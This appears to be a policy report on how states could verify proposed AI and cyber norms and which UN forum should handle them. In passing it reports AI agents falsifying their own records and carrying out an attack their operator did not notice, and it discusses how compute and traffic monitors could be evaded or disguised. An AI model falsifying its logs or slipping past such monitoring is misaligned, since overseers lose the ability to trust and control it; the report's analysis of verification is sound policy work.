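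The owner of the erased port database knows exactly what happened to it, but only the attacker's records would show whether a human approved the erasure, as the norm on human approval requires. Nayak and colleagues give a cyber system full marks for auditability only if its operators log every action, keep the log, and let a body outside the unit that deployed it review it. That body could be the attacker's own military inspectorate or a parliamentary committee, whose review may satisfy the attacker's citizens but not the port's government.

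The approval norm has a further gap because it applies only to AI systems, so a government could claim that a human hacker made the mistake. The victim might suspect an AI agent from the speed of the intrusion, but speed isn't proof, since human hackers also automate much of their work. The developer of a closed model could tell, because the agent would have run on its servers. If a military unit ran its own copy of a model, no outside developer would have that evidence.

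Outsiders can't see a state's stock of vulnerabilities until somebody uses or leaks it. Investigators who discover an attack using a zero-day learn that the attacker had the flaw that day, but the attacker can claim to have found it only a week earlier. RAND's study of zero-day exploits, which Reinhold and Reuter cite, put their average life at 6.9 years. A state that ignored a six-month limit could therefore expect to go unnoticed for years, unless AI has shortened that period. The other half of the draft norm, which tells states not to block or delay reports by others, is easier to check because companies and researchers know when an official has pressured them. China's punishment of Alibaba over the Log4j report became public within weeks.

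The 90-day delay before developers publish a highly cyber-capable model is the easiest of the promises to check. The release has a date, outsiders can run the model to measure its hacking ability, and the response teams that should have had early access know whether they got it. The main dispute would be over whether a model was capable enough to be covered. A developer could claim that its own tests before release showed nothing unusual, as Z.ai might have done if it had tested GLM-5.3 less carefully. A private sale of the weights to a gang would leave no public trace. Outsiders would also find it hard to learn whether a government knew that criminals were running a model on servers in its territory.

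### Who did it, and who would believe the answer?

For most of these norms, checking compliance means tracing an attack to whoever ordered it, which is called attribution. Investigators compare the code, servers and targets with those of earlier attacks, and intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and human sources. Physical evidence sometimes helps too. In 2013 the security company Mandiant cited expanded network capacity at a site in China as evidence that an army unit there was hacking American companies. To avoid attribution, attackers work through computers in uninvolved countries and plant traces that point to someone else.

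Nayak and colleagues found that attribution was fairly strong in all eleven state operations they studied, while legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. Hackers stayed in American critical infrastructure for at least five years during the Volt Typhoon campaign, and no international mechanism responded. The study is good evidence that identifying the attacker does not by itself bring consequences. It is much weaker evidence of how often attribution succeeds, because the sample includes only operations that had already been attributed.

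Investigators who identify the hackers must also establish which government is responsible. A state is responsible for the actions of its own military units, but if it works through a criminal group or contractor, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case sets a demanding test. A state that finances, equips and organizes a group, and even chooses its targets, is not responsible for the group's actions on that basis alone. A norm can set a lower standard than a court does, but governments that want to deny involvement will cite the higher one.

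An accusation also has to convince states that cannot investigate for themselves. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a March 2026 commentary, says that states have no agreed method for attributing attacks, that most lack the necessary skills and intelligence, and that those with both are reluctant to share. The EU's 27 members can pool their information and jointly name an attacker, which carries more weight than an accusation from one government. Russia or China can still dismiss the accusation as the position of a hostile bloc.

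Researchers and companies have therefore discussed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, in which nongovernmental experts would investigate attacks by a published, standard method. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* notes that the idea has not gained widespread political support. The consortium would lack intercepted messages and would depend on victims to share their network records. It would be most useful for investigating poisoned datasets, because the samples and often the history of changes are public, so experts in any country could repeat each step. Even then, the experts would more often establish what somebody did to the data than which government was responsible.

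### What AI changes in attribution

Attacks that use AI can leave investigators evidence they did not have before. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to its model as well as the effects on their victims. It could therefore estimate how many minutes a person spent approving each stage, which the victims' network records would not have shown. Agents also write down their reasoning, whereas human hackers rarely leave notes about their motives. METR's investigators could read this reasoning after the attack on Hugging Face.

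The same two cases also show the limits. Only Anthropic held the full record of the campaign, and a Chinese official can reasonably ask why anyone should believe an American company that accuses China but won't publish its evidence. At OpenAI, some agents falsified their own records, and the company did not at first realize that its agents were behind the attack. A government that runs many agents could likewise sincerely deny an attack that its own software had carried out.

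No provider can observe how hackers use an open-weight model if they run it on their own machines. Identifying the model doesn't help much either, since anyone can download it. The hackers that CrowdStrike linked to a DeepSeek model, for example, could be from anywhere. If every group uses the same few models to write its tools, agents may also remove some of the clues that investigators rely on, such as working hours, spelling mistakes and a preferred style of code.

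These few incidents can't show whether investigators now identify attackers correctly more often or less. They suggest that attackers who rent access to a closed model will become easier to identify. The strongest intelligence services, whose compliance matters most, will probably become harder to identify because they can run models on their own hardware.

### Self-reporting, peer review and notification

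States can also report on themselves. Shortly before the Global Mechanism's first plenary, the EU gave other governments an overview of what it does to implement all eleven norms. According to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), the overview's entry on norm (b), which concerns incidents, lists the agencies that share information and the procedures they use to assess attacks. A reader can tell from this who would weigh the evidence, but not whether anyone did so before a particular accusation.

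A state's report on how it implements the UN norms is little guarantee that it follows them. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, counted 55 EU measures that put the norms into practice and found that the EU had done more about norms that call for action than about those that call for restraint. He did not cover what member states do on their own, although they control foreign and security policy and would be the ones to carry out any hacking abroad. Few governments have reported in detail. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on implementation. Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published papers that link national measures to particular norms. Russia is on that list even though the US and UK governments blame it for the NotPetya attack.

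A report is more useful when someone else holds a matching record. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which the Stimson Center examines as a possible model, members report their exports and imports of conventional weapons every year. The treaty has no explicit enforcement mechanism, but others can compare the reports and notice when one side omits a sale that the other reported. Governments could similarly publish how many vulnerabilities they reviewed, reported and kept past the six-month limit. Software makers could confirm the number reported. Outsiders would have to take the other two figures on trust, though a government that claimed to have kept none past the limit would be hard to believe.

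Signed statements could support these figures. Scher suggests that, under an international agreement, AI companies have five or more employees from different divisions attest that no forbidden research is under way. A military could adapt this by having its lawyers and operations chiefs certify each year that a person had approved every destructive action by an agent. Scher says the method is cheap but would not stop a highly competent adversary. It would constrain states much more if their officials risked prosecution for signing false statements.

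States could question one another about their reports through peer review. In *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN*, Meyer (2025) recalls that ICT4Peace proposed a "Cyber Peer Review" in 2020, modeled on the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering for their human rights records. Meyer thinks it would help close an "accountability deficit", since a state that accuses another in the plenary can expect the accused to call the charge disinformation. A scheduled review is less confrontational because every state has its turn. If states accepted it, reviewers could ask for a missing equities procedure or for the tests behind a model's release, but they couldn't verify answers about secret operations.

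Notification has the more limited use of removing a state's excuse that it did not know of an attack. The draft implementation checklist already includes this step. The draft norm on cyber-capable models applies to states that "learn" of an attack from their territory, and a dated notice would settle when they learned of it. But the victim has to notice the attack first, and may hesitate to share its investigators' findings with a government that could itself be the attacker. Borghard and Lonergan's *Confidence Building Measures* (2018) treats measures of this general kind as a substitute for arms control where that is not achievable, and as a support for norms.

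Telling a state about harmful activity on its territory does not make it act. The CircleID commentary describes fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. The compounds are large, fixed and in known locations, yet local authorities tolerate and sometimes protect them, so better evidence would change little there.

### Comparing stockpiles without opening them

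*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the least visible of the four subjects, the vulnerabilities that states hold. It proposes a way for rival states to find out which vulnerabilities they have in common without revealing the rest. Each state would describe every vulnerability it holds in a standard form that names the product, the type of weakness and the vulnerable function. The states' computers would then run a joint calculation that reveals only whether two or more states have entered the same vulnerability.

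A match gives both holders a reason to report the flaw, because neither can count on being the only one able to use it and a patch would protect their own networks. The design assumes that any participant may cheat, so nobody can alter or withdraw an entry, and no central authority runs the system. It also avoids the secure areas built into Intel's processors, because relying on them would require states to trust the country that makes the chips.

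The system has three weaknesses as a check on a disclosure norm. It can miss a match if experts describe the same flaw differently, or report a false match if they describe different flaws the same way. More seriously, each state decides what to enter and can leave out its most valuable flaws. The calculation also doesn't show how long a state has held a flaw, so it could not enforce a six-month limit.

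The scheme might be most useful for measuring how often rival services hold the same flaws. The case for a short time limit depends on that rate, which RAND's estimate could not capture. If three or four services compared even part of their stocks, they could judge from the share of matches how safe their secrets were. AI creates a new risk, because a state whose models find thousands of flaws could enter all of them to learn which ones its rivals hold, and then defend itself against those before anybody reports them.

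### Could chip inspections detect a cyberattack?

Research on verifying AI agreements looks more promising at first because it starts with hardware. Advanced models need specialized chips, which a few companies make and inspectors can count. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that states have managed in nuclear arms control. His argument concerns AI development that uses thousands of chips.

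The first step is to find the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centers today, but the work is labor-intensive and can't be continuous. Chips could also report their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times a chip's responses to trusted servers, since a signal takes longer to travel farther. It also suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later agreements. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

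The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. Most of the research tries to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference). An offensive cyber agent needs only inference. The table shows how much each check could verify.

| Check | Can it tell training from inference? | Can it tell an attack from other inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and chip use | Often, but an operator could disguise training at a cost of perhaps 20 percent | No |
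| Slow connections between small groups of chips | Yes, by making large training runs impractical, unless training across many sites improves | No |
| Recording all traffic in and out, for later checks | Probably, if inspectors can re-run part of the work | Only if inspectors read the content |
| Software that reads all prompts and answers | Yes | Sometimes |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the 20 percent estimate and explains why slow connections could work. Training links thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a group of about 128 chips can run a model with little contact with other chips. This difference doesn't depend on what the model is writing. A chatbot explaining the rules of football and an agent probing a port's firewall both produce streams of text and code, which look much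 the same from outside the building.

To tell them apart, someone has to read the text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture everything passing in and out of a cluster, so that parties who distrust each other could check it later. Scher describes classifiers that would read prompts, answers and the use of other software to look for forbidden AI research, and AI companies already run similar filters against misuse. Such classifiers could also look for cyberattacks, but users can disguise their requests, and a classifier can't easily tell whether someone is looking for a flaw to patch it or to exploit it. An intelligence service would also have to let foreign software read its operations as they happened, the same intrusion that ruled out inspecting networks.

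Even a government that accepted all this could run its attacks somewhere else. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for any limit on AI research, and he says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight advanced chips. Cyber operations probably need little more than that. The models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network used so little computing that no inspector would notice it in a data center's power consumption.

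Chip checks could still help with the delay on highly cyber-capable models. A training run for a frontier model is large enough to detect, and Scher and Thiergart cite one at Meta that made a data center's power consumption jump by tens of megawatts. Foreign governments that knew of such a run could ask in advance when the developer planned to publish the model. Traffic records could also help a laboratory notice that its model weights were being transferred out. Both uses would support the norms, but neither would reveal an attack in progress.

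Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to uncover secret AI projects. The same is probably true of hacking, because the people who know that an officer skipped an approval, or that a flaw stayed secret for three years, work inside the service. Scher's model is the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants' families. But breaking a voluntary norm brings no fines that could fund such rewards, and most governments would treat an officer who told the UN about a secret operation as a traitor.

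### Can a norm work without verification?

The eleven existing norms have no verification, and their poor record gives no reason to expect new ones to enforce themselves. But verification also does less than its advocates sometimes suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. States are evidently reluctant to accuse each other formally, even with a strong treaty behind them.

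A norm can work without checks if a state would lose by breaking it. Nobody can verify the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, but neither government had a reason to break it. States would also have little reason to break a norm requiring human approval for destructive AI agents, because commanders want to know what their software is about to destroy.

Goodwill is not enough to make states keep a rule they could profit from breaking in secret, such as a ban on stealing AI model weights. The 2015 US-Chinese pledge against stealing trade secrets collapsed even though investigators could detect at least some of the thefts. States would also be tempted to break limits on keeping software vulnerabilities secret, but a state that expects others to find a flaw soon has its own reason to report it, whether or not its rivals keep the rule.

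Domestic oversight could check some of what foreign inspectors cannot. A parliamentary committee or an independent auditor with security clearance can read approval logs and count vulnerabilities without exposing them to a rival. But this works only where governments allow such oversight, and officials in those countries will object that they are being watched while their adversaries are not. The objection is fair, though weaker for rules that those officials have their own reasons to follow.

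ICT4Peace's *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace* (2022) notes that comprehensive nuclear agreements also seemed out of reach at first, and that limited, practical steps led to them over time. The comparison is less encouraging about technology than about politics, because nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. A sensible first step for AI and cyber norms would be a promise that outsiders can already check. If a few developers delayed releasing their strongest open-weight models, and response teams abroad confirmed that they had received early access, other governments would have seen a promise kept.

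## Which UN body could take up AI and cyber norms?

The Global Mechanism is the best place for states to agree on the wording of AI and cyber norms, because it deals with the eleven norms, which apply to a state whichever of its agencies acts. But it is slow and gets too little input from the people who build AI models. The UN bodies that deal with AI have more of that expertise, but the General Assembly divided the subject between them, so some can discuss only civilian AI and others only military AI. Cyber operations often involve both. Two of the four candidate norms therefore fit the Mechanism well, while the other two fall partly within its remit and partly within another body's.

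| Venue | Subject | Members | How it decides | Calendar | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism, plenary | ICT security, including new norms | All 193 UN members | Consensus | One week a year | Cyber diplomats, and outside organizations that no state has blocked |
| Global Mechanism, first thematic group | Specific ICT security challenges | All 193 | Adopts nothing, but can lead to draft recommendations | Shares one week a year with the second group, starting in December 2026 | Briefers whom states nominate |
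| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Non-military AI | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Adopts nothing; its co-chairs write a summary | Up to two days a year, next in May 2027 | Broad, including AI companies |
| Scientific panel on AI | Research on non-military AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Issues its own reports, without prescribing policy | One report a year, plus optional briefs | AI science |
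| General Assembly's talks on military AI | Military AI | All UN members, with NGOs attending | The talks adopt nothing; the Assembly can vote on resolutions | Three days in June 2026 | Disarmament diplomats and NGOs |
| Expert group under the weapons convention | Lethal autonomous weapons | 128 states parties | Consensus | Two more years, to 2028 | Weapons and the law of war |
| Security Council | Threats to international peace | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members | At any time | Whoever it invites |

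### What the founding resolutions exclude

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created both the Dialogue and the panel, limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain". In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the limit applied only to the resolution itself, so a state could have argued that the panel might study military uses later. The final text ruled out that argument by explicitly applying the limit to the panel's and the Dialogue's activities.

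The limit is in the resolution's preamble, which gives background. The numbered decisions that follow are broader and give the Dialogue subjects such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and open AI models. A delegation could therefore raise criminals' use of AI for hacking, or the theft of model weights, without leaving the mandate. If it raised military use of the same AI models, any other delegation could cite the preamble to object.

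The talks on military AI have the opposite limit. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, does not cover AI in the civilian domain.

Suppose a military unit downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a foreign port. The Dialogue could discuss whether the developer should have published the weights, and the military talks could discuss what the unit did with them. Neither could draft a rule covering both actions, although the attack depended on both. Separating civilian from military uses makes even less sense for intelligence services. China's state security service is a civilian body, while the NSA belongs to the US Department of War, so the same operation might count as civilian if China ran it and military if the United States did.

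### Cyber risks at the first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Cyber risks seem to have played a small part. The article finds very little common ground in the participants' statements on which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. It identifies access to AI technology as the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

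The article is about human rights and may have left out remarks on hacking, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced at the Dialogue, which concern child safety, help for countries that lack AI skills, a fund for AI, and AI's effect on the environment. According to the same account, the panel's preliminary report stresses human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

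The panel could still help with cyber norms. It may write thematic briefs, and one could set out how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. It could not recommend a 90-day delay, because its reports must be "non-prescriptive". Nor could it supply the missing estimate of how often two teams find the same software flaw, since it only reviews existing research. A yearly report is also slow for a field in which open models catch up in four to seven months. The panel itself has warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

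The Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, matters more than the first. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

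### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The General Assembly's talks on military AI have barely begun. UN members and NGOs met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The resolution behind the meeting invited states to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals", so they could have raised a rule on human approval for cyber agents. But the meeting only had to produce a factual summary for the First Committee, according to UNODA. Another round would presumably need another resolution.

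These talks have wide support, but not from the strongest military powers. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries had opposed it in committee a month earlier. The Assembly also demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against, a year after Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's text also covered communications and other supporting systems, but the vote suggests that extending the Biden-Xi statement to cyber agents could be hard.

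The talks on autonomous weapons are older and closer to producing a text. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In November, the convention's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

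That was less than most states wanted. About 100 countries favored binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final report asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day.

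Even if the experts succeed, their instrument will probably not cover offensive cyber agents. An autonomous weapon in these talks is a system that selects and attacks targets on its own, using its sensors and a stored description of them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An agent that chooses its own way into a port's network loosely fits the first half of that description, but it has no sensors in the ordinary sense, and erasing a cargo database is rarely lethal. The convention also applies only in armed conflict, whereas states carry out most cyber operations in peacetime. Its rules would not bind the roughly one-third of UN members that have not joined it.

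### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can impose a legal duty on every state. It did so in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from armed groups. A rule to keep the most dangerous hacking models from criminals could be worded similarly, but it would be harder to enforce, because weapons materials are scarce and mostly under state control, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Western governments would also resist a binding rule that companies could use against competitors who publish their models.

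The Council has so far only debated AI. In September 2025 Guterres warned it that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt critical infrastructure within minutes, according to the United Nations. When Altman and Amodei addressed it a year later, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organizations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian news site CNews. EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Microsoft's Frederick Humphries told the Council that the median time from the discovery of a software weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. In the same debate India complained that export controls and licensing were widening the technology gap with poorer countries, IANS's *India warns against terrorists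 deploying emerging technologies* reports.

Even interested governments ask little of the Security Council. In a joint statement on AI, for example, four countries urged states to work together to anticipate and address risks, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes as making room for dialogue without forcing early decisions. The Council would be more useful in an emergency, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid when the two governments involved were close to war, because it can meet within hours, while the Mechanism's plenary might be ten months away. The Council would be much less useful if one of the two governments had a veto.

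### Where each of the four norms fits

The draft norm against hidden functions in public AI models belongs in the Global Mechanism. It builds on norm (i), and the Mechanism's first thematic group could take it up as a supply chain problem. The Dialogue could discuss how developers should screen their training data, but not data poisoning by a military unit. Protecting data centers from hackers also belongs in the Mechanism, as an interpretation of norm (f).

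The limit on keeping software vulnerabilities secret fits the Mechanism even more clearly. It extends norm (j) and does not mention AI, so the AI bodies would have little reason to discuss it. Humphries' figure is a reason for the thematic group to discuss the limit early, since victims now have less time to patch than they did when the experts wrote norm (j).

None of the Mechanism, the military-AI talks and the weapons convention fully covers human approval for destructive agents. The military-AI talks have the most natural mandate if an army launches the agent, but not if a civilian spy agency does. The weapons convention has the most experience with the phrase "human control", but its definition of a weapon does not suit these agents. The Mechanism should therefore write the rule and borrow from the other two. Lopez Conte proposes applying lessons in the other direction, from the cyber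 talks to military AI.

The release delay for cyber-capable models is the hardest norm to assign to a UN body, because its two sentences belong in different ones. Under the first, states would make developers wait 90 days. That is a matter of civilian AI governance, and the Dialogue's mandate includes both open models and poorer countries' access to AI. Under the second, states would act against attacks from their territory, which extends norm (c). The Dialogue cannot adopt either sentence, and cyber diplomats may not want to regulate when a company publishes a product. States could split the norm, but poorer countries would accept the delay only if their response teams got early access, and the Mechanism already covers those teams. It would be better to keep the whole norm in the Mechanism and use the Dialogue to find out whether developers would cooperate.

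### One home or several?

Small countries have the strongest practical reason to want one UN body for AI and cyber norms. Two simultaneous UN processes on cyber security strained their diplomats, and AI has added more meetings. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on a resolution about AI governance because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A ministry with one official for all of these subjects cannot follow both the cyber norms talks in New York and the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva.

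A single negotiation also lets states trade concessions. Thailand, for example, might accept a delay in the release of open models in return for access to closed ones, but only if the same diplomats discuss both. If one body recommended the delay and another postponed the access program, Thailand would have accepted the delay and received nothing in return.

The argument for involving several bodies is that no single one has all the knowledge it needs. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin make a version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, published in the yearbook of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI. They interpret AI's appearance on the agendas of many forums in 2025 as a recognition that it needs a multifaceted response. The Mechanism has expertise in the norms but not in AI models, and one government's objection can keep an AI laboratory out of its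 plenary. At the Mechanism's organizational session in March 2026, the International Chamber of Commerce argued that states reach worse agreements without industry and technical experts, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

If a single body handles the subject, a deadlock there could also stall the whole discussion. At the same session, Israel wanted strict consensus in the Mechanism's subsidiary bodies too, on procedure as well as substance. If states accepted that, one delegation might hold up a thematic group over which expert to invite. The United States said it would not support any expansion of the mandate that implied gaps in international law or created new binding obligations. A delegation that wanted to avoid the subject could cite that position, although it does not rule out a voluntary norm.

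On balance, one body should write the norms and the others should inform it. This wouldn't need a new mandate. A state could nominate a member of the scientific panel to the pool of experts who brief the thematic group. Because panel members serve as individuals, they could presumably answer questions about military hacking that the panel's own report has to leave out. UNIDIR could do something similar. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), it opened a center on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and was about to add a forum on military AI in October. Its director was vague about what the forum would do, but few other institutions working on AI and security are funded by all five countries.

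### Forum shopping

Diplomats call it forum shopping when a state takes an issue to the body whose rules or members suit it best. Russia gave a clear example in November 2026. In Geneva, it used the consensus rule to keep the word "negotiate" out of the text on autonomous weapons. Four days later in New York, where a majority was enough, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had taken place. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

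Opponents accuse Russia of using the same method on the Global Mechanism. In October, Russia brought the First Committee a draft resolution on ICT security that favored a binding treaty. Ukraine's delegate said that Russia could not control the Mechanism from inside and so was controlling it from outside, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Russia called its wording neutral and faithful to earlier UN work. The First Committee receives the Mechanism's reports, so a majority there could put pressure on a body that is supposed to act by consensus.

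The United States tends to object to the forum. After refusing to widen the Mechanism's mandate and rejecting global AI governance at the Security Council, it told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain. Each objection may be sincere, but together they let the United States avoid arguing against proposed norms and leave few places in the UN where other governments could ask it to accept a limit.

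China has an alternative in technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, adopted a standard for testing foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in March 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn it into a working test system. An ITU standard would not set rules for state behavior, but it could settle how to measure whether a model is dangerous, which is much of what China wants from the Mechanism. Chinese engineers might therefore write the tests even if American officials keep the subject out of the Mechanism.

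States also choose forums for reasons many people would approve of. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons went to the First Committee partly because the consensus rule in Geneva had held them up for years. The 163 votes they won there did not produce a treaty, but they showed how isolated the opponents were. If states could not go around a consensus body, its most reluctant member could block any new rules.

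The danger for AI and cyber norms is that two bodies adopt conflicting texts. According to CNews, Russia's draft calls for wider access to AI and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. Suppose the Assembly adopts it and the Mechanism later recommends a 90-day delay for the strongest open-weight models, with early access for foreign response teams. A government that wants its developers to release models immediately could cite the Assembly, while one that wants to keep its models within its borders could cite the Mechanism and ignore the early access provision.

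Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Supporters of cyber norms could ask for the same respect for the Mechanism by proposing a standard sentence for every UN text on AI that touches on hacking. It would reaffirm the eleven norms and leave any additions to the Mechanism. The sentence would be easy to include, but a majority trying to bypass the Mechanism would leave it out.

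## Would all UN member states agree?

The 193 UN member states will probably not all accept a separate norm on AI in the next five years, but they may well agree on how some of the eleven existing norms apply to it. Most governments that spoke about norms at the Global Mechanism's first plenary, in July 2026, wanted to put the existing norms into practice before writing new ones. Few of them would block a new text for that reason alone. The bigger obstacles are the United States, which resists UN rules on AI, and a group of eight states, including Russia and China, that claims a veto over procedure as well as wording.

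### Positions at the July plenary

Delegations made 35 statements in the 21 July debate on norms, according to the United Nations transcript, and only China asked for a norm on AI. The table groups governments by what they said about adding to the eleven existing norms.

| Position | Who took it | Reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Write new voluntary norms now | China, Iran | China put AI first. Iran wants the chair to compile a draft from earlier proposals. |
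| Open to additions | Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, Morocco, Philippines, Thailand | Armenia and Brazil insist on consensus. The Philippines wants experience with the existing norms to show whether more would help. |
| Put the existing norms into practice first | EU, Pacific Islands Forum, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland | Many states still lack the staff, laws and institutions to apply the eleven. |
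| No need for more, at least for now | Botswana, Israel, Vanuatu | Botswana considers the norms and existing law sufficient. Israel wants states to comply with the norms they have. |
| Prefer binding rules | Cuba, Russia | Cuba says voluntary norms depend too much on political will. |
| Did not speak in the norms debate | United States, Britain, India | Russia spoke only to answer Ukraine's accusations. |

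The EU spoke for 37 states and the Pacific Islands Forum for 14 UN members and the Cook Islands, so their two statements covered more than a quarter of the UN. But counting states is a poor guide to the outcome, because the Mechanism doesn't vote, and a government that would rather work on something else can still let a text pass. South Korea opposed new norms only "at this stage". Kiribati, one of the strongest supporters of implementation, did not rule them out and suggested that states take stock at the first review conference. For these states the dispute is about what to do first, and it could ease by 2030 or 2031.

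The United States, Britain and India have not said whether they support AI-specific norms, so the most important positions have to be inferred. On 20 July the American delegate spoke about outside organizations and described cyberspace as the creation of "private, Western companies". Washington had already refused in March to support any wider mandate that implied gaps in international law, and at the Security Council in September it rejected global governance of AI. It would almost certainly object to a UN norm specifying which guardrails American companies should build. It has less reason to object to a statement that existing norms apply to AI, since that would imply there is no gap.

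Britain, which has published an account of how it carries out the norms, would probably accept guidance on applying them to AI without pushing for a twelfth norm. India objects to export controls that widen the technology gap, so it would scrutinize anything that delayed the release of open models. Russia's position is clearer. Its delegation spent the July session pressing for binding agreements, but it also wanted improvements to the UN's directory of emergency contacts, according to NAMIB, so it is open to some practical steps short of a treaty.

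### Why so many governments prefer the old norms

Some governments worry that adding a norm would reopen the existing eleven. Costa Rica wanted the Mechanism to consolidate earlier agreements rather than revisit them, and Kiribati made the same request about the thematic groups. The worry has some basis, since Cuba told the July debate that the norms "do not enjoy universal acceptance" because not every state helped to write them, although the General Assembly has since endorsed them. If states opened the list for AI, Cuba could ask for changes to other norms, and Iran could demand a norm on sanctions in return for its agreement.

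The consensus rule also protects the existing norms, since Cuba cannot remove one that others want to keep. A state is more likely to refuse to reaffirm the old norms in a report until it gets a new one. A report can also leave out wording that some states value, even if no one has repealed it. On 22 July Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, regretted that the 2025 final report had not kept explicit language on international humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript.

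Small states have a more practical reason. Kiribati's delegate said the country had neither the diplomats nor the experts to spare for an open-ended renegotiation. Tonga, where ransomware encrypted the national health information system last year, argued that each hour of drafting takes an hour away from helping states apply the norms. But both countries belong to the Pacific Islands Forum, which listed automated vulnerability discovery among the AI threats it wanted to discuss. Its members might support a short text that someone else had drafted and that came with training, but they are much less likely to support the broad compilation of new norms that Iran wants.

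Singapore made a more principled argument for waiting. Its delegate said states will be able to identify the gaps only when they have built the capacity to apply the norms. South Africa likewise expects implementation to reveal what is missing. Applying a norm does reveal gaps within it. A government that tries to apply norm (c), for example, will soon learn that it can't tell when criminals are using its networks. But it won't learn from applying the eleven norms whether a foreign intelligence service may copy a laboratory's model weights, because none of them clearly deals with that act. Building national capacity also takes years, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months.

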